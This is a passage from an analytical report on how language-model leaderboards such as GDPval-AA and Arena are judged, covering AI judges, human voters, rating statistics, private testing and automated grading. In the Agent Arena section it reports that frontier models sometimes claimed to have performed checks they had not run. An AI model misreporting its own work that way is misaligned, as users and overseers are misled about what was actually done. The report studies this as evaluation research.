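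New prompts were often a bigger problem than new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judge was less accurate on questions that were not in its training data, by as much as 10 points. An operator who replaces the prompts, as Arena-Hard did, would have to retrain such a judge for that reason alone.

None of the four leaderboards uses a judge of this kind. Their judges are much larger general-purpose models, which may adapt better to unfamiliar answers. The study also measured accuracy on single pairs of answers and did not rank models. If a judge lost a few points of accuracy on the newest models, closely matched models would be somewhat harder to separate. Their order could also change if the judge lost more accuracy on one than on the other, which is quite possible when one writes in a style the judge has never seen.

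## GDPval-AA: a frontier leaderboard judged by older models

GDPval-AA ranks the newest models of late 2026, and its judges are models that many of the ranked models have surpassed. Artificial Analysis, the testing company that runs GDPval-AA, included it in the Intelligence Index, the company's composite score for language models, for most of 2026.

### The tasks and the verdicts

The tasks come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation. One task is to make a stage plan for a touring band, a one-page PDF that shows where every musician, microphone and loudspeaker goes and lists the numbered inputs and outputs. The tasks would take a professional about seven hours on average.

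OpenAI's main measure had experts blindly rank a model's files against a professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying on 47.6% of tasks. The experts particularly liked its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Each comparison took more than an hour, which is too slow for a leaderboard that keeps adding models.

Artificial Analysis therefore uses language models as judges. Each ranked model attempts every task once, as an agent, with up to 250 turns to run code, search the web and look at images before it submits its finished files. A judge then receives the task, the reference files and two models' submissions, labelled only A and B, and decides which submission is better. The judge receives documents both as text and as page images.

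Models compete with one another rather than with a fixed anchor. The first matches spread each new model over many tasks, judges and opponents, and later ones mostly pair models with similar ratings, because a lopsided match gives little information. This design avoids the score ceiling of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, since the rating of a model that beats all the others can keep rising, but it doesn't remove any ceiling set by the judge's ability.

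### From one judge to three

GDPval-AA joined the Index in January 2026, as part of an overhaul that VentureBeat reported as a response to tests becoming obsolete. Gemini 3 Pro was then the only judge. Artificial Analysis said it had tested the model for self-preference, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 2, which replaced the single judge with a rotating panel and set the rating of human professionals' work at 1000.

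The current panel consists of Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both set to high effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol, set to medium. One of the three judges each comparison, and Gemini judges all tasks with audio or video. Claude Opus 5 came out in July, so at least one judge must have changed since the June launch. Artificial Analysis says the later move to version 2.1 changed only the rating scale, so it replaced the judge without changing the version number.

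Rotating the judges reduces the effect of a judge's self-preference but doesn't remove it. On the Elo scale, a lead of d points corresponds to a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 100-point lead means a 64% win rate. If one of the three judges raises the win rate of its own developer's models by 10 percentage points, the average across the panel rises by 3.3 percentage points, or about 23 Elo points between evenly matched models. Artificial Analysis found minimal such bias in a different panel, which it uses for legal tasks.

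The human baseline in version 2 gives another reason for caution. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1638, which is 638 points above the baseline. Taken literally, that gap means the judges would prefer its work to a professional's on 97.5% of tasks. OpenAI's experts had rated the best model of nine months earlier as good as or better than the professional on fewer than half. Models improved a great deal in those months, and the gap probably comes from chains of matches between models rather than many direct comparisons with human work. But the judges may also like AI-made files more than experts do.

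### How close an automatic grader came to the experts

OpenAI tested this for a grader of its own. It trained a model based on GPT-5 to compare files the way the experts did. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a preference for the AI model's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the professional's work as 0, and defined agreement as

agreement = 1 − |expert's verdict − grader's verdict|

Identical verdicts count as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie against a win as 0.5. On this scale, agreement averaged 65.7% between the grader and an expert, and 70.8% between two experts.

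The five-point shortfall is larger than it looks, because tossing a coin would already give 50%. If there were no ties and all mistakes were independent, these figures would mean each expert was right about 82% of the time and the grader about 74%. But some of the experts' disagreements were probably matters of taste, where neither verdict was wrong.

The averages also overstate how well the grader judges leading models. Both agreement rates were highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. The grader did worse on the output of OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to models' tendency to favour their own answers. They also left out 12 of the 220 tasks, such as those that needed internet access or a programming language other than Python. OpenAI calls the grader experimental and still recommends human experts.

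GDPval-AA's judges are newer than GPT-5 and may be better at this, but their task is harder because files from two leading models are often closer in quality than files from a model and a professional. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved a group of grading checks to a newer model in August, it chose that model for its agreement with human judgment, and most Index scores changed by less than a point. Its description of GDPval-AA, however, includes no agreement rate between the panel and experts.

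### Allowing for the judges' mistakes

Ratings on version 2 drifted as new models joined. Claude Fable 5 started at 1818 in June and had fallen to about 1756 in July, according to systems-analysis.ru. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) changed how it sampled matches and re-anchored the scale to make ratings more stable. Version 2.1 then fixed the scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Unlike the anchors discussed so far, this model doesn't have to compete against every other contestant.

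Version 2.1 also replaced the Bradley-Terry model with Crowd-BT, a variant for comparisons made by a crowd of annotators who are not equally reliable. Each judge k has a quality ηₖ, the probability that it reports the correct winner rather than the wrong one. The standard form is

P(judge k prefers i to j) = ηₖpᵢⱼ + (1 − ηₖ)(1 − pᵢⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability that i beats j. This is the random-error formula from the section on theory, with e = 1 − η, and fitting it undoes the compression that such errors cause. If a model wins 60% of its matches against another, the ordinary fit puts it 70 Elo points ahead. With η = 0.9 the gap becomes 89 points, and with η = 0.8 it becomes 120.

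Like the corrections described earlier, this also widens the confidence intervals, so close models are no easier to separate. Artificial Analysis reports that the ranking stayed largely the same. When judges have different values of η, the fit also gives more weight to the better judges. In the sister test AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis fits η separately for each kind of comparison, such as analysis or presentation. If GDPval-AA uses one value for the whole panel, Crowd-BT stretches the scale but weights all judges equally.

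The fit can estimate η without any correct verdicts to compare against, because η limits how often a strong model can win. With η = 0.9, even a model whose work is always worse would win about one match in ten. But mistakes in lopsided matches may be a poor guide to mistakes in close ones. Artificial Analysis also estimates η from past judgments, which mostly concern earlier models. Suppose the judges erred on 10% of those comparisons and now err on 30% of comparisons between the newest models. A model that is truly better on 60% of tasks would then win 54% of its matches, and a correction based on η = 0.9 would raise that only to 55%. The leaderboard would show a gap of 35 points instead of 70, so the correction would miss the loss of accuracy that matters most once the ranked models are stronger than their judges.

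### Separability in late November 2026

These are the top 15 entries on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. "Max" and "xhigh" are settings for how much effort a model puts into a task.

| Rank | Contestant | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1866 | 1840 to 1892 |
| 2 | Muse Wonder Full (max) | 1857 | 1832 to 1882 |
| 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | 1829 to 1883 |
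| 4 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 1838 | 1815 to 1861 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh) | 1836 | 1814 to 1858 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1830 | 1803 to 1857 |
| 7 | Qwen4 Max | 1809 | 1785 to 1833 |
| 8 | Muse Wonder (max) | 1770 | 1747 to 1793 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1767 | 1749 to 1785 |
| 10 | Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh) | 1753 | 1729 to 1777 |
| 11 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max) | 1746 | 1725 to 1767 |
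| 12 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (xhigh) | 1742 | 1720 to 1764 |
| 13 | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh) | 1741 | 1723 to 1759 |
| 14 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1733 | 1709 to 1757 |
| 15 | Claude Opus 5 (max) | 1730 | 1712 to 1748 |

The 15 entries make 105 pairs. In 56 of them, the two entries' intervals do not overlap, so separability is 53%. (The intervals of Qwen4 Max and Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort meet at 1785, which counts as an overlap.) Four models appear at two settings each. Counting only the better setting leaves 11 models and 55 pairs, and the intervals do not overlap in 30 of those pairs, or 55%.

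Each of the first six entries lies clearly above each of the last eight, which accounts for 48 of the 56 separated pairs. Among the first six, all 15 pairs overlap. Among the last eight, only one of the 28 pairs is separated, Claude Fable 5.1 (max) and Claude Opus 5. The leaderboard therefore shows which group a model belongs to but very little about how it ranks within that group.

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level, treating the ratings as independent, would separate 64 of the 105 pairs, but still none among the top six. The leader is 36 points above the sixth entry, short of the 37.5 needed for significance.

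More matches would remove only some of the uncertainty in the ratings. An interval of ±26 points takes at least 700 independent matches between equals, but each contestant has submitted work for only 220 tasks, so further matches would mostly re-judge the same files. That would average out some of the judges' noise, but not the luck in a model's single attempt at each task or in the choice of tasks.

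In June, Claude Fable 5 led the second-placed model by 180 points, equivalent to a predicted win rate of 74%. The top model's lead is now 9 points, or 51%. The new scale probably did not cause this drop, because Crowd-BT tends to widen gaps.

A judge ceiling is possible, but the table doesn't clearly show one. Claude Opus 5, one of the three judges, ranks 15th as a contestant, even at a higher effort setting than it uses for judging. The other two judges are not in the top 15. Yet the panel rates six entries at least 100 points above Claude Opus 5, so it can recognise work that is better than that judge's own. The scores of the last eight entries, which are much closer to that judge's level, are also about as crowded as those of the first six.

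### Why the order differs from the Index

GDPval-AA had the largest weight in the Index in June, at 20%. Artificial Analysis froze each model's rating when the model joined and converted it to a score of (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to between 0 and 1. Claude Fable 5's 180-point lead on GDPval-AA therefore accounted for 1.8 points of its four-point lead on the Index.

In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed GDPval-AA among three tests it was removing from the Index in version 5.0. The list includes no reason. Artificial Analysis had cited saturation when it removed IFBench in June and GPQA Diamond in September. GDPval-AA continues as a separate leaderboard, and its three judges still affect Index scores through the pairwise part of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a set of 91 tasks from four simulated business projects.

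Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Index but is sixth on GDPval-AA. Noise alone could explain that, since its interval overlaps the leader's, but other differences are too large for noise to explain. When version 5.0 of the Index came out, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one point behind Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind. On GDPval-AA, Kimi K3.1 Pro is level with Opus 5.5 within the margin of error. GPT-6 Astra joined the Index while GDPval-AA was still part of it, but no OpenAI model is in GDPval-AA's top 15, which would put GPT-6 Astra at least 136 points behind Opus 5.5.

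Kimi's position probably reflects the different skills that GDPval-AA and the Index test. Much of its deficit on the Index comes from science and expert questions, which matter less for stage plans and spreadsheets. It also leads Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks checked by programs, so its strength doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. Muse Wonder Full, second on GDPval-AA, also leads GDP.pdf, where a judge marks answers about long professional documents against expert-written criteria.

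The evidence on GPT-6 Astra is less clear. In September it scored 33.2% on GDP.pdf, against 26.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, yet Fable 5.1 is ninth on GDPval-AA and Astra is not listed. GDP.pdf requires only written answers, so the Claude models may score higher on GDPval-AA because of how their files look. That is not necessarily a fault in the judges, since OpenAI's experts also admired Claude's layouts.

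The software around the models also affects their scores. Artificial Analysis runs every model in its own agent program, Stirrup, and some models may work better in their developer's tools. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate, as judged by human experts, by 5 percentage points by prompting it to check its files carefully. Between evenly matched models, that gain equals about 35 Elo points, nearly the gap between first and sixth place.

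Finally, the judges may miss what makes some work better. For example, a financial model with a subtle error can look correct to a judge that only reads the files.

New data could distinguish between these explanations. If noise is responsible, the order of the top six should change when the models attempt the same tasks again. Running the same models in their developers' own tools, with the same judges, would measure the effect of Stirrup. To test the judges, Artificial Analysis could have a stronger panel re-judge the stored files. It already uses Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 to mark legal work. If Claude Fable 5.2 ranked higher with the new panel, the old panel probably missed something, although both panels could share a bias. Separate results for each judge would also show whether Claude Opus 5 favours Claude models.

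Only experts can check for a bias that all the judges share. For first place against sixth, the predicted win rate is 55%, so an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take nearly 600 expert comparisons at more than an hour each. Checking the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra would take far fewer. If the gap is 136 points, Opus 5.5 should win 69% of the time, and about 45 comparisons would be enough if experts never made mistakes, or about 110 if they disagree as often as OpenAI's did. An even split would mean that the panel is wrong about this pair, while a clear preference for Opus 5.5 would suggest that it is better at these tasks.

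## Human voters as judges of frontier models

GDPval-AA uses no human judges, but Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), which supplied the human ranking in earlier sections, still depends on them. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users, who had cast over 82 million votes. Most of them know less about medicine or law than a frontier model does, so if AI judges struggle to judge models that know more than they do, human voters might too.

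### What a voter can and cannot judge

Voters write their own prompts and know what they wanted. If someone asks for a birthday speech and prefers answer A, then A is the better speech for that person, however capable the models are. On questions of taste and usefulness, the voter's preference determines which answer is better, so voters can't become too weak to judge the models, as an AI judge can.

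Judging answers to other prompts takes knowledge the voter doesn't have. People usually ask which medicines interact with a blood thinner because they don't know, so they are unlikely to notice if the answer leaves one out. Experts with time and a checklist can do better, as the EuroExec graders did, but a typical voter has neither.

In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. Software splits each answer into separate claims, and AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the comparison, and these results count for 25% of the score by default. Arena checked more than two million claims this way. In text comparisons, answers averaged about five checkable claims, and 87% of the claims were true, or roughly two false claims for every three answers.

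A model's score for factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with its score from human votes. Most of the top models by votes lost points when factual accuracy counted for more, but that largely follows from the weak correlation, because the leaders on one measure tend to score closer to average on a nearly unrelated one.

The weak correlation suggests that voters often miss factual errors or don't mind them, but it doesn't prove either. An answer that makes few claims can be accurate but of little use, and voters are right to mark it down. The average also gives a wrong date the same weight as a wrong dose. The search agents are themselves AI judges, although they can search the web and so don't have to know the answer already.

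A more direct test would show voters pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and measure how often they pick the right one. If that share fell towards 50% with each new generation of models, voters would be approaching the limit of their ability to judge correctness.

### Votes that name no winner

Voters can also mark both answers as bad. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), Peter Gostev of Arena reported how often they did so when both models were among the top 25. The share was 17% to 20% before reasoning models arrived, about 12% after the release of OpenAI's o1, and about 9% in the latest period. On software questions that Arena classed as expert, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. Results also improved a lot in mathematics, but less in medicine, finance and law.

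Voters therefore still find fault with some answers from the best models. The decline probably reflects real progress, and Gostev notes that people now make harder requests, which would hide some of the improvement. But the rate would also fall if the models' mistakes became harder to see, because a voter who believes a wrong answer has no reason to call it bad.

Draws are harder to interpret. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang et al., 2025) reports that draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated very easy and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones. A draw may mean that the prompt was too easy to separate the two models, even if one is much stronger. As models improve, both models in a battle will answer more prompts correctly, so the draw rate could rise even if voters' judgment doesn't change.

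A recent change has made that trend harder to follow. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into battles, and votes from these battles have counted towards the rankings since May. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site discards these battles if the user skips the vote, so every vote it keeps has a winner. A falling tie rate across all votes could therefore reflect only the growing share of these battles.

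### The top ten within 22 points

LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* copies scores from Arena's public data. The table shows seven of the top ten text models on 22 October 2026. The other three, ranked sixth to eighth, scored between 1495.7 and 1503.2.

| Rank | Contestant | Score | 95% interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1517.2 | 1510.6 to 1523.8 | 10,083 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1508.7 | 1501.9 to 1515.5 | 10,322 |
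| 3 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1508.7 | 1500.6 to 1516.8 | 6,001 |
| 4 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1503.3 | 1499.1 to 1507.5 | 44,253 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1503.2 | 1497.3 to 1509.1 | 16,343 |
| 9 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1495.7 | 1491.2 to 1500.2 | 43,997 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 1495.6 | 1490.2 to 1500.9 | 20,506 |

First and tenth place are 21.6 points apart, so the leader should win about 53% of its battles with the tenth model. The intervals do not overlap in 7 of the 21 pairs in the table, which gives a separability of 33%. Six days later Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with a score of 1527.5, widening the spread to about 30 points.

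The top models were probably further apart in 2024 than in October 2026. In the human ratings that Xu and colleagues used for *The Progress Illusion*, the six best of 21 models ranged from 1209 to 1285, and a 76-point lead gives a win rate of 61%. The top six in October 2026 were at most 21.5 points apart. The comparison is rough because the 21 models were not the whole leaderboard, and some of the missing ones may have scored between these six.

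GDPval-AA's top ten entries span 113 points, about five times as much as Arena's top ten. This doesn't show that its AI judges are better than Arena's human voters at telling models apart, because the tasks are very different and GDPval-AA's rating method widens gaps. Its intervals are also three to six times as wide as those in the table above.

Arena's ordinary prompts may be too easy to show how much the models differ. In a price comparison from about September 2026, Arena lists Claude Fable 5 at 1506 points and $40 per million tokens (the units of text that developers charge for), and GLM-5.3 Flash at 1475 points and $0.21. With that gap in points, Claude Fable 5 should win only about 54% of battles between the two, though it costs about 190 times as much. Either the cheaper model is nearly as good for what most visitors ask, or many visitors can't see what the more expensive one does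 better.

When the leaders are this close, very few votes decide first place. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that on most platforms, removing less than 0.3% of the ratings was enough to change the top model. This is a worst case, in which the ratings are chosen for their effect on the ranking. Removing the same number at random would rarely change the top model.

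### Expert prompts

In November 2025 LMArena introduced a separate ranking for expert prompts, the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specific and demanding reasoning. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared this ranking with the general one for 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025.

On general prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were nearly tied, with scores of 1460 and 1465. On expert prompts they scored 1545 and 1440, which raises Claude's predicted win rate against Grok from 49% to 65%. Since people judged both sets of prompts, the voters' ability can't fully explain the near-tie in the general ranking. Voters notice differences between the two models, but the usual mix of prompts hid them.

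These two models are an extreme case. Claude Opus 4.5 gained more from expert prompts than any other model, and Grok 4.1 was among those that lost points. Reasoning models gained a median of 15 points and other models lost 9. The expert ranking also has only 5.5% of the votes, which makes its confidence intervals about four times as wide. Two similar models therefore need a larger gap on expert prompts to be clearly separated.

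The ranking also selects hard prompts without selecting expert voters. Someone who writes a detailed question about tax law may be a tax lawyer or may have copied it from one. Even an expert can miss an error in a long answer when voting takes one click. The larger gaps therefore show that voters prefer some models on hard questions, but not that those models are more often right.

### Style and position

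Like AI judges, voters are influenced by length and formatting. Arena's default ranking corrects for this with style control, which adds the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model. The fitted model estimates how much each feature helps an answer win, and the published scores exclude that advantage.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published with 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, found that these style effects had stayed fairly stable over time. A stable preference matters more as the models get closer in quality, like the style bonus in the section on theory. Style control covers only the features that Arena measures, so it may miss a flattering tone. It could also remove some real quality differences from the scores, as a similar correction did with the human-scored summaries.

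Arena found two more biases in the votes from converted chats. One favoured the answer on the left, much as some AI judges favour one position. The other favoured models from the developer whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. In the 2025 data, for example, Gemini models won more often when they continued a conversation that another Gemini model had started. Voters may have been loyal to the developer, but its models may also have given better answers. Arena now estimates both effects and corrects for them.

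Developers can also tune a model to the voters' taste. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one it released to the public. The site later said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also added the public version to the ranking.

### Private tests and unequal sampling

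*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. Google had 10. A developer could test several variants under hidden names and publish only the best score. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

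Publishing only the best score inflates it even if all the variants are equally good, because each score is partly luck and the highest of several is usually a lucky one. If the luck has a standard deviation of σ, the highest score among equally good variants is on average 0.56σ too high with two variants, 1.5σ with ten and 2.2σ with fifty.

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can choose between noisy scores still benefits from the noise. With intervals of about ±21 points, keeping the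 better of two copies gains about 6 points on average.

The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect with many variants. Singh and colleagues' paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one section and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. The 11-point estimate is close to what the simple formula gives, since a few thousand votes leave a standard deviation of about 5 points.

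In a top ten that spans 22 points, 11 extra points would lift the tenth model to fourth place until enough new votes arrived, though LMArena calls a boost of this size minimal. In September 2025, the site began marking the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until the models collected enough votes after release, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025).

Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared in far more battles than others. A single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from Reka, a small developer, appeared in more than 3.3%. LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also said its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer.

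One dispute, over open models' share of the data, is mostly about definitions. LMArena said the paper put that share at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The paper's similar figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. It lists open-weight models separately at 29.7%, for a combined 38.6%.

More battles narrow a model's confidence interval and provide more prompts to learn from. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that training on data like a leaderboard's can greatly raise an AI-judged score. But LMArena pointed out that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that human voters would have preferred the retrained model.

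In July 2025 the operators began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often. This made the ranking more representative but widened the confidence intervals, so more models now share a rank.

### A model trained to predict the vote

Collecting enough votes on a new model takes days, so in July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which produces a provisional score in under an hour. Its judge is a reward model, which rates the quality of an answer with a single number. Arena trained it on millions of human votes to give the higher number to the answer people preferred.

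To rate a new model, AutoEval has it answer prompts from real battles. The reward model scores the new answer and an existing one, and converts the difference into a probability that a voter would prefer the new answer. Arena then treats these probabilities as votes, combines them with human votes on the other models, and computes the ranking as usual.

Arena trained AutoEval's reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on more than 40 models released later. The rank correlation between its scores and those from human votes was above 0.98. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time, and beyond 15 points it was always right. When models were within 5 points of each other, live votes couldn't separate them either.

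These results look less impressive for the top of the ranking. The models in 13 of the 21 pairs in the October 2026 table are less than 10 points apart, so the 90% figure doesn't cover them. The 5-point limit also depends on the number of votes and is a poor measure of how discerning the voters are. A 5-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 50.7%, and detecting it takes about 30,000 direct comparisons by the formula in the theory section.

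Arena also reports that its reward model predicts votes 8% to 10% more accurately than AI judges based on Gemini 3 and GPT-5. If those judges predicted 60% of votes correctly, the reward model would predict about 65% to 66% if Arena means a relative gain, or 68% to 70% if it means percentage points. Arena says that the AI judges had trouble making the final choice between two strong answers.

That could be a sign of a judge ceiling, but the comparison can't establish it, because the reward model was trained on millions of examples of what Arena's voters like and the other judges were not. The other judges may also have detected mistakes that the voters missed, which would lower their accuracy on this test whenever they preferred a correct answer to a more popular wrong one. AutoEval's success shows that a model can learn the voters' preferences well enough to rank newer models, but not that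 those preferences are correct.

The evidence comes from Arena, which sells evaluations, and the test covered only models released within about three months of the training data. Arena says voters' expectations keep changing and differences between models are becoming subtler, so it will have to keep retraining the reward model. It must also decide how to treat ties, which can mean two good answers or two poor ones.

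### Scoring what happens in a session

A single vote is a poor way to assess an agent that works for an hour on someone's files. In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens. A model's score on each signal is

average outcome in its sessions − average outcome across all models

With random assignment, a model gets easier users or tasks only by chance. The first version averaged five signals. Three came from the user: whether they marked the task as a success, whether they praised or complained, and whether they accepted the agent's response to a correction. The other two came from the agent's tool use: how quickly it recovered from a failed command and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist.

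People who try to use an agent's work may find faults that they would have missed in a quick comparison of two answers, but they can still miss others. The *Arena Alignment Index*, which Arena published in October 2026 using data from 90,000 sessions, found that even frontier models sometimes claimed to have performed checks when they had not. A user who believes such a claim may well mark the task as a success.

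On 30 September Arena changed how it calculates steerability, its signal for corrections. The old score counted only what an agent did after a user had corrected it. Suppose that over 100 turns, users correct agent A 30 times and it fixes 27 mistakes, while they correct agent B 5 times and it fixes 4. Under the old score, A would get 90% and B 80%, although B needed far fewer corrections. Arena explained that the newest frontier models need fewer corrections and got no credit for it. The new score covers every assessable turn, so getting something right the first time also counts.

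The old score failed because the models had improved, not because users had become unable to judge them. A measure of how well agents recover from mistakes becomes less useful when the best agents make few. Arena found the same fault in its score for failed commands, and on 12 October replaced it with the number of failures per command. An AI judge now decides which commands failed, because simple rules had often got this wrong. Part of a leaderboard built on human use therefore depends on an AI judge again.

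### Two kinds of ceiling

A large number of voters can make up for weak individual judgment. If voters recognise the better answer to a specialist question only 55% of the time, and their mistakes are random, a model that is better on 60% of prompts wins 51% of the votes. That lead takes about 15,500 votes to detect, and several models in Arena's top 25 have more than 40,000 votes. Most of those votes are on new prompts, so they also average out the luck of which prompts were chosen. An AI judge can't do the same on a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts.

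But expert prompts, which probably need the most votes, get the fewest. If 5.5% of a model's votes are on expert prompts, a model with 44,000 votes has only about 2,400 on those prompts, far short of 15,500.

More votes also can't remove a mistake that most voters share. In Arena's data, the effects of style and position on votes are direct evidence of such biases, and the weak link between votes and factual accuracy suggests another. AI judges have similar biases, and they also favor their own answers, a bias human voters don't have. In a study published in September 2026, Arena found that AI judges chose their own answers 70% more often than people chose those answers, though some of the AI judges' choices may have been right.

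AI judges are cheaper and faster than human voters, as Arena-Hard and AutoEval show, and an operator can replace one with a stronger model. Arena can recruit experts or give voters better tools, but it can't replace its millions of visitors in the same way.

Human voters change over time, and nobody decides when. In its 2025 analysis, LMArena kept scores comparable over time by fixing one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points. This stops the whole scale from drifting, but voters may still expect more of an answer than they did two years earlier. Researchers can still run an old AI judge with open weights on new models, but they can't have the voters of 2024 judge the models of 2026 by the standards they had then.

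## The move to tests and expert-written criteria

Arena can't turn its visitors into specialists, but a benchmark's operator can hire specialists before testing any model. They write a test, a correct answer or a list of criteria for each task, and marking the answers then takes much less knowledge. The Intelligence Index is an example of how far one operator has moved in this direction. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of November 2026 combines nine benchmarks, which score answers in four ways:

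| How answers are scored | Benchmarks and their weights | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A program decides | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%), CritPt v2 hard subset (10%), AutomationBench-AA (5%) | 40% |
| A model compares the answer with a reference | AA-Omniscience (15%), HLE-Diamond (10%) | 25% |
| A model applies written criteria, in FrontierCode alongside tests | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), GDP.pdf (5%) | 20% |
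| Models apply criteria and also choose between pairs of submissions | AA-Briefcase (15%) | 15% |

Language models still grade responses in benchmarks that make up 60% of the Index, but they mostly check each response against a prepared answer or criterion. Only AA-Briefcase has judges choose the better of two submissions, and only for analytical quality and presentation. In June, GDPval-AA alone made up 20% of the Index and was scored entirely by such choices.

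### Test suites and proof checkers

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in areas such as system administration, data processing and security. For each task, the model works as an agent at a command line for up to 500 steps. The task's tests then run in an environment isolated from the agent's, and the attempt succeeds only if every test passes. A model far better than any before it could still get full credit, because the tests check what the work does and don't rely on another model to understand it.

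These verdicts are exact, but the ranking is not, because there are so few tasks. Each model attempts every task three times. For a model that succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 3.6 points if the three attempts are independent and 6.2 points if they always end the same way. Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses the same method for research work, has 70 tasks, so a lead of 9 percentage points amounts to about six tasks. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra has that lead over GPT-6 Astra, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

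Programs can also check for damage. AutomationBench-AA has 657 office workflows in simulated versions of products such as Gmail and Salesforce. A program inspects the apps' final state, and a model that completes every objective still scores zero if it changed something it should have left alone.

In mathematics, a program can check a whole proof if a person or a model writes it in a formal language such as Lean, where each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program only has to check those rules, so it can verify a proof that no available judge could have found or even followed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Proofs in ordinary prose are much harder to mark reliably, as the lenient marking of university-level proofs showed.

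A proof checker can't confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. For example, it will accept a proof of any claim about whole numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3, because there are no such numbers. Someone who knows the subject still has to read the statement, although it is usually far shorter than the proof. The checker also accepts both illuminating and clumsy proofs, so it can't rank two models that both prove the theorem.

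### Matching a reference answer

HLE-Diamond has 1,000 short-answer questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. They are a refined selection from *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which experts in dozens of subjects wrote because leading models were already scoring over 90% on popular tests such as MMLU. The model being tested writes an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna checks whether the answer matches the reference answer.

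A judge that compares answers with a reference can reject correct ones, as Omni-Judge did when they were in an unfamiliar form. A program can catch some of these mistakes. In AA-AnalystAgent, a test of 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents, a numerical check passes any answer that equals the reference in the right units and at the right precision, even if the judge rejected it. The check never fails an answer, so the judge still decides all the others. Artificial Analysis reported that scores rose slightly when it moved several tests to newer graders in August, and attributed this to more robust grading. The older graders had probably rejected some correct answers.

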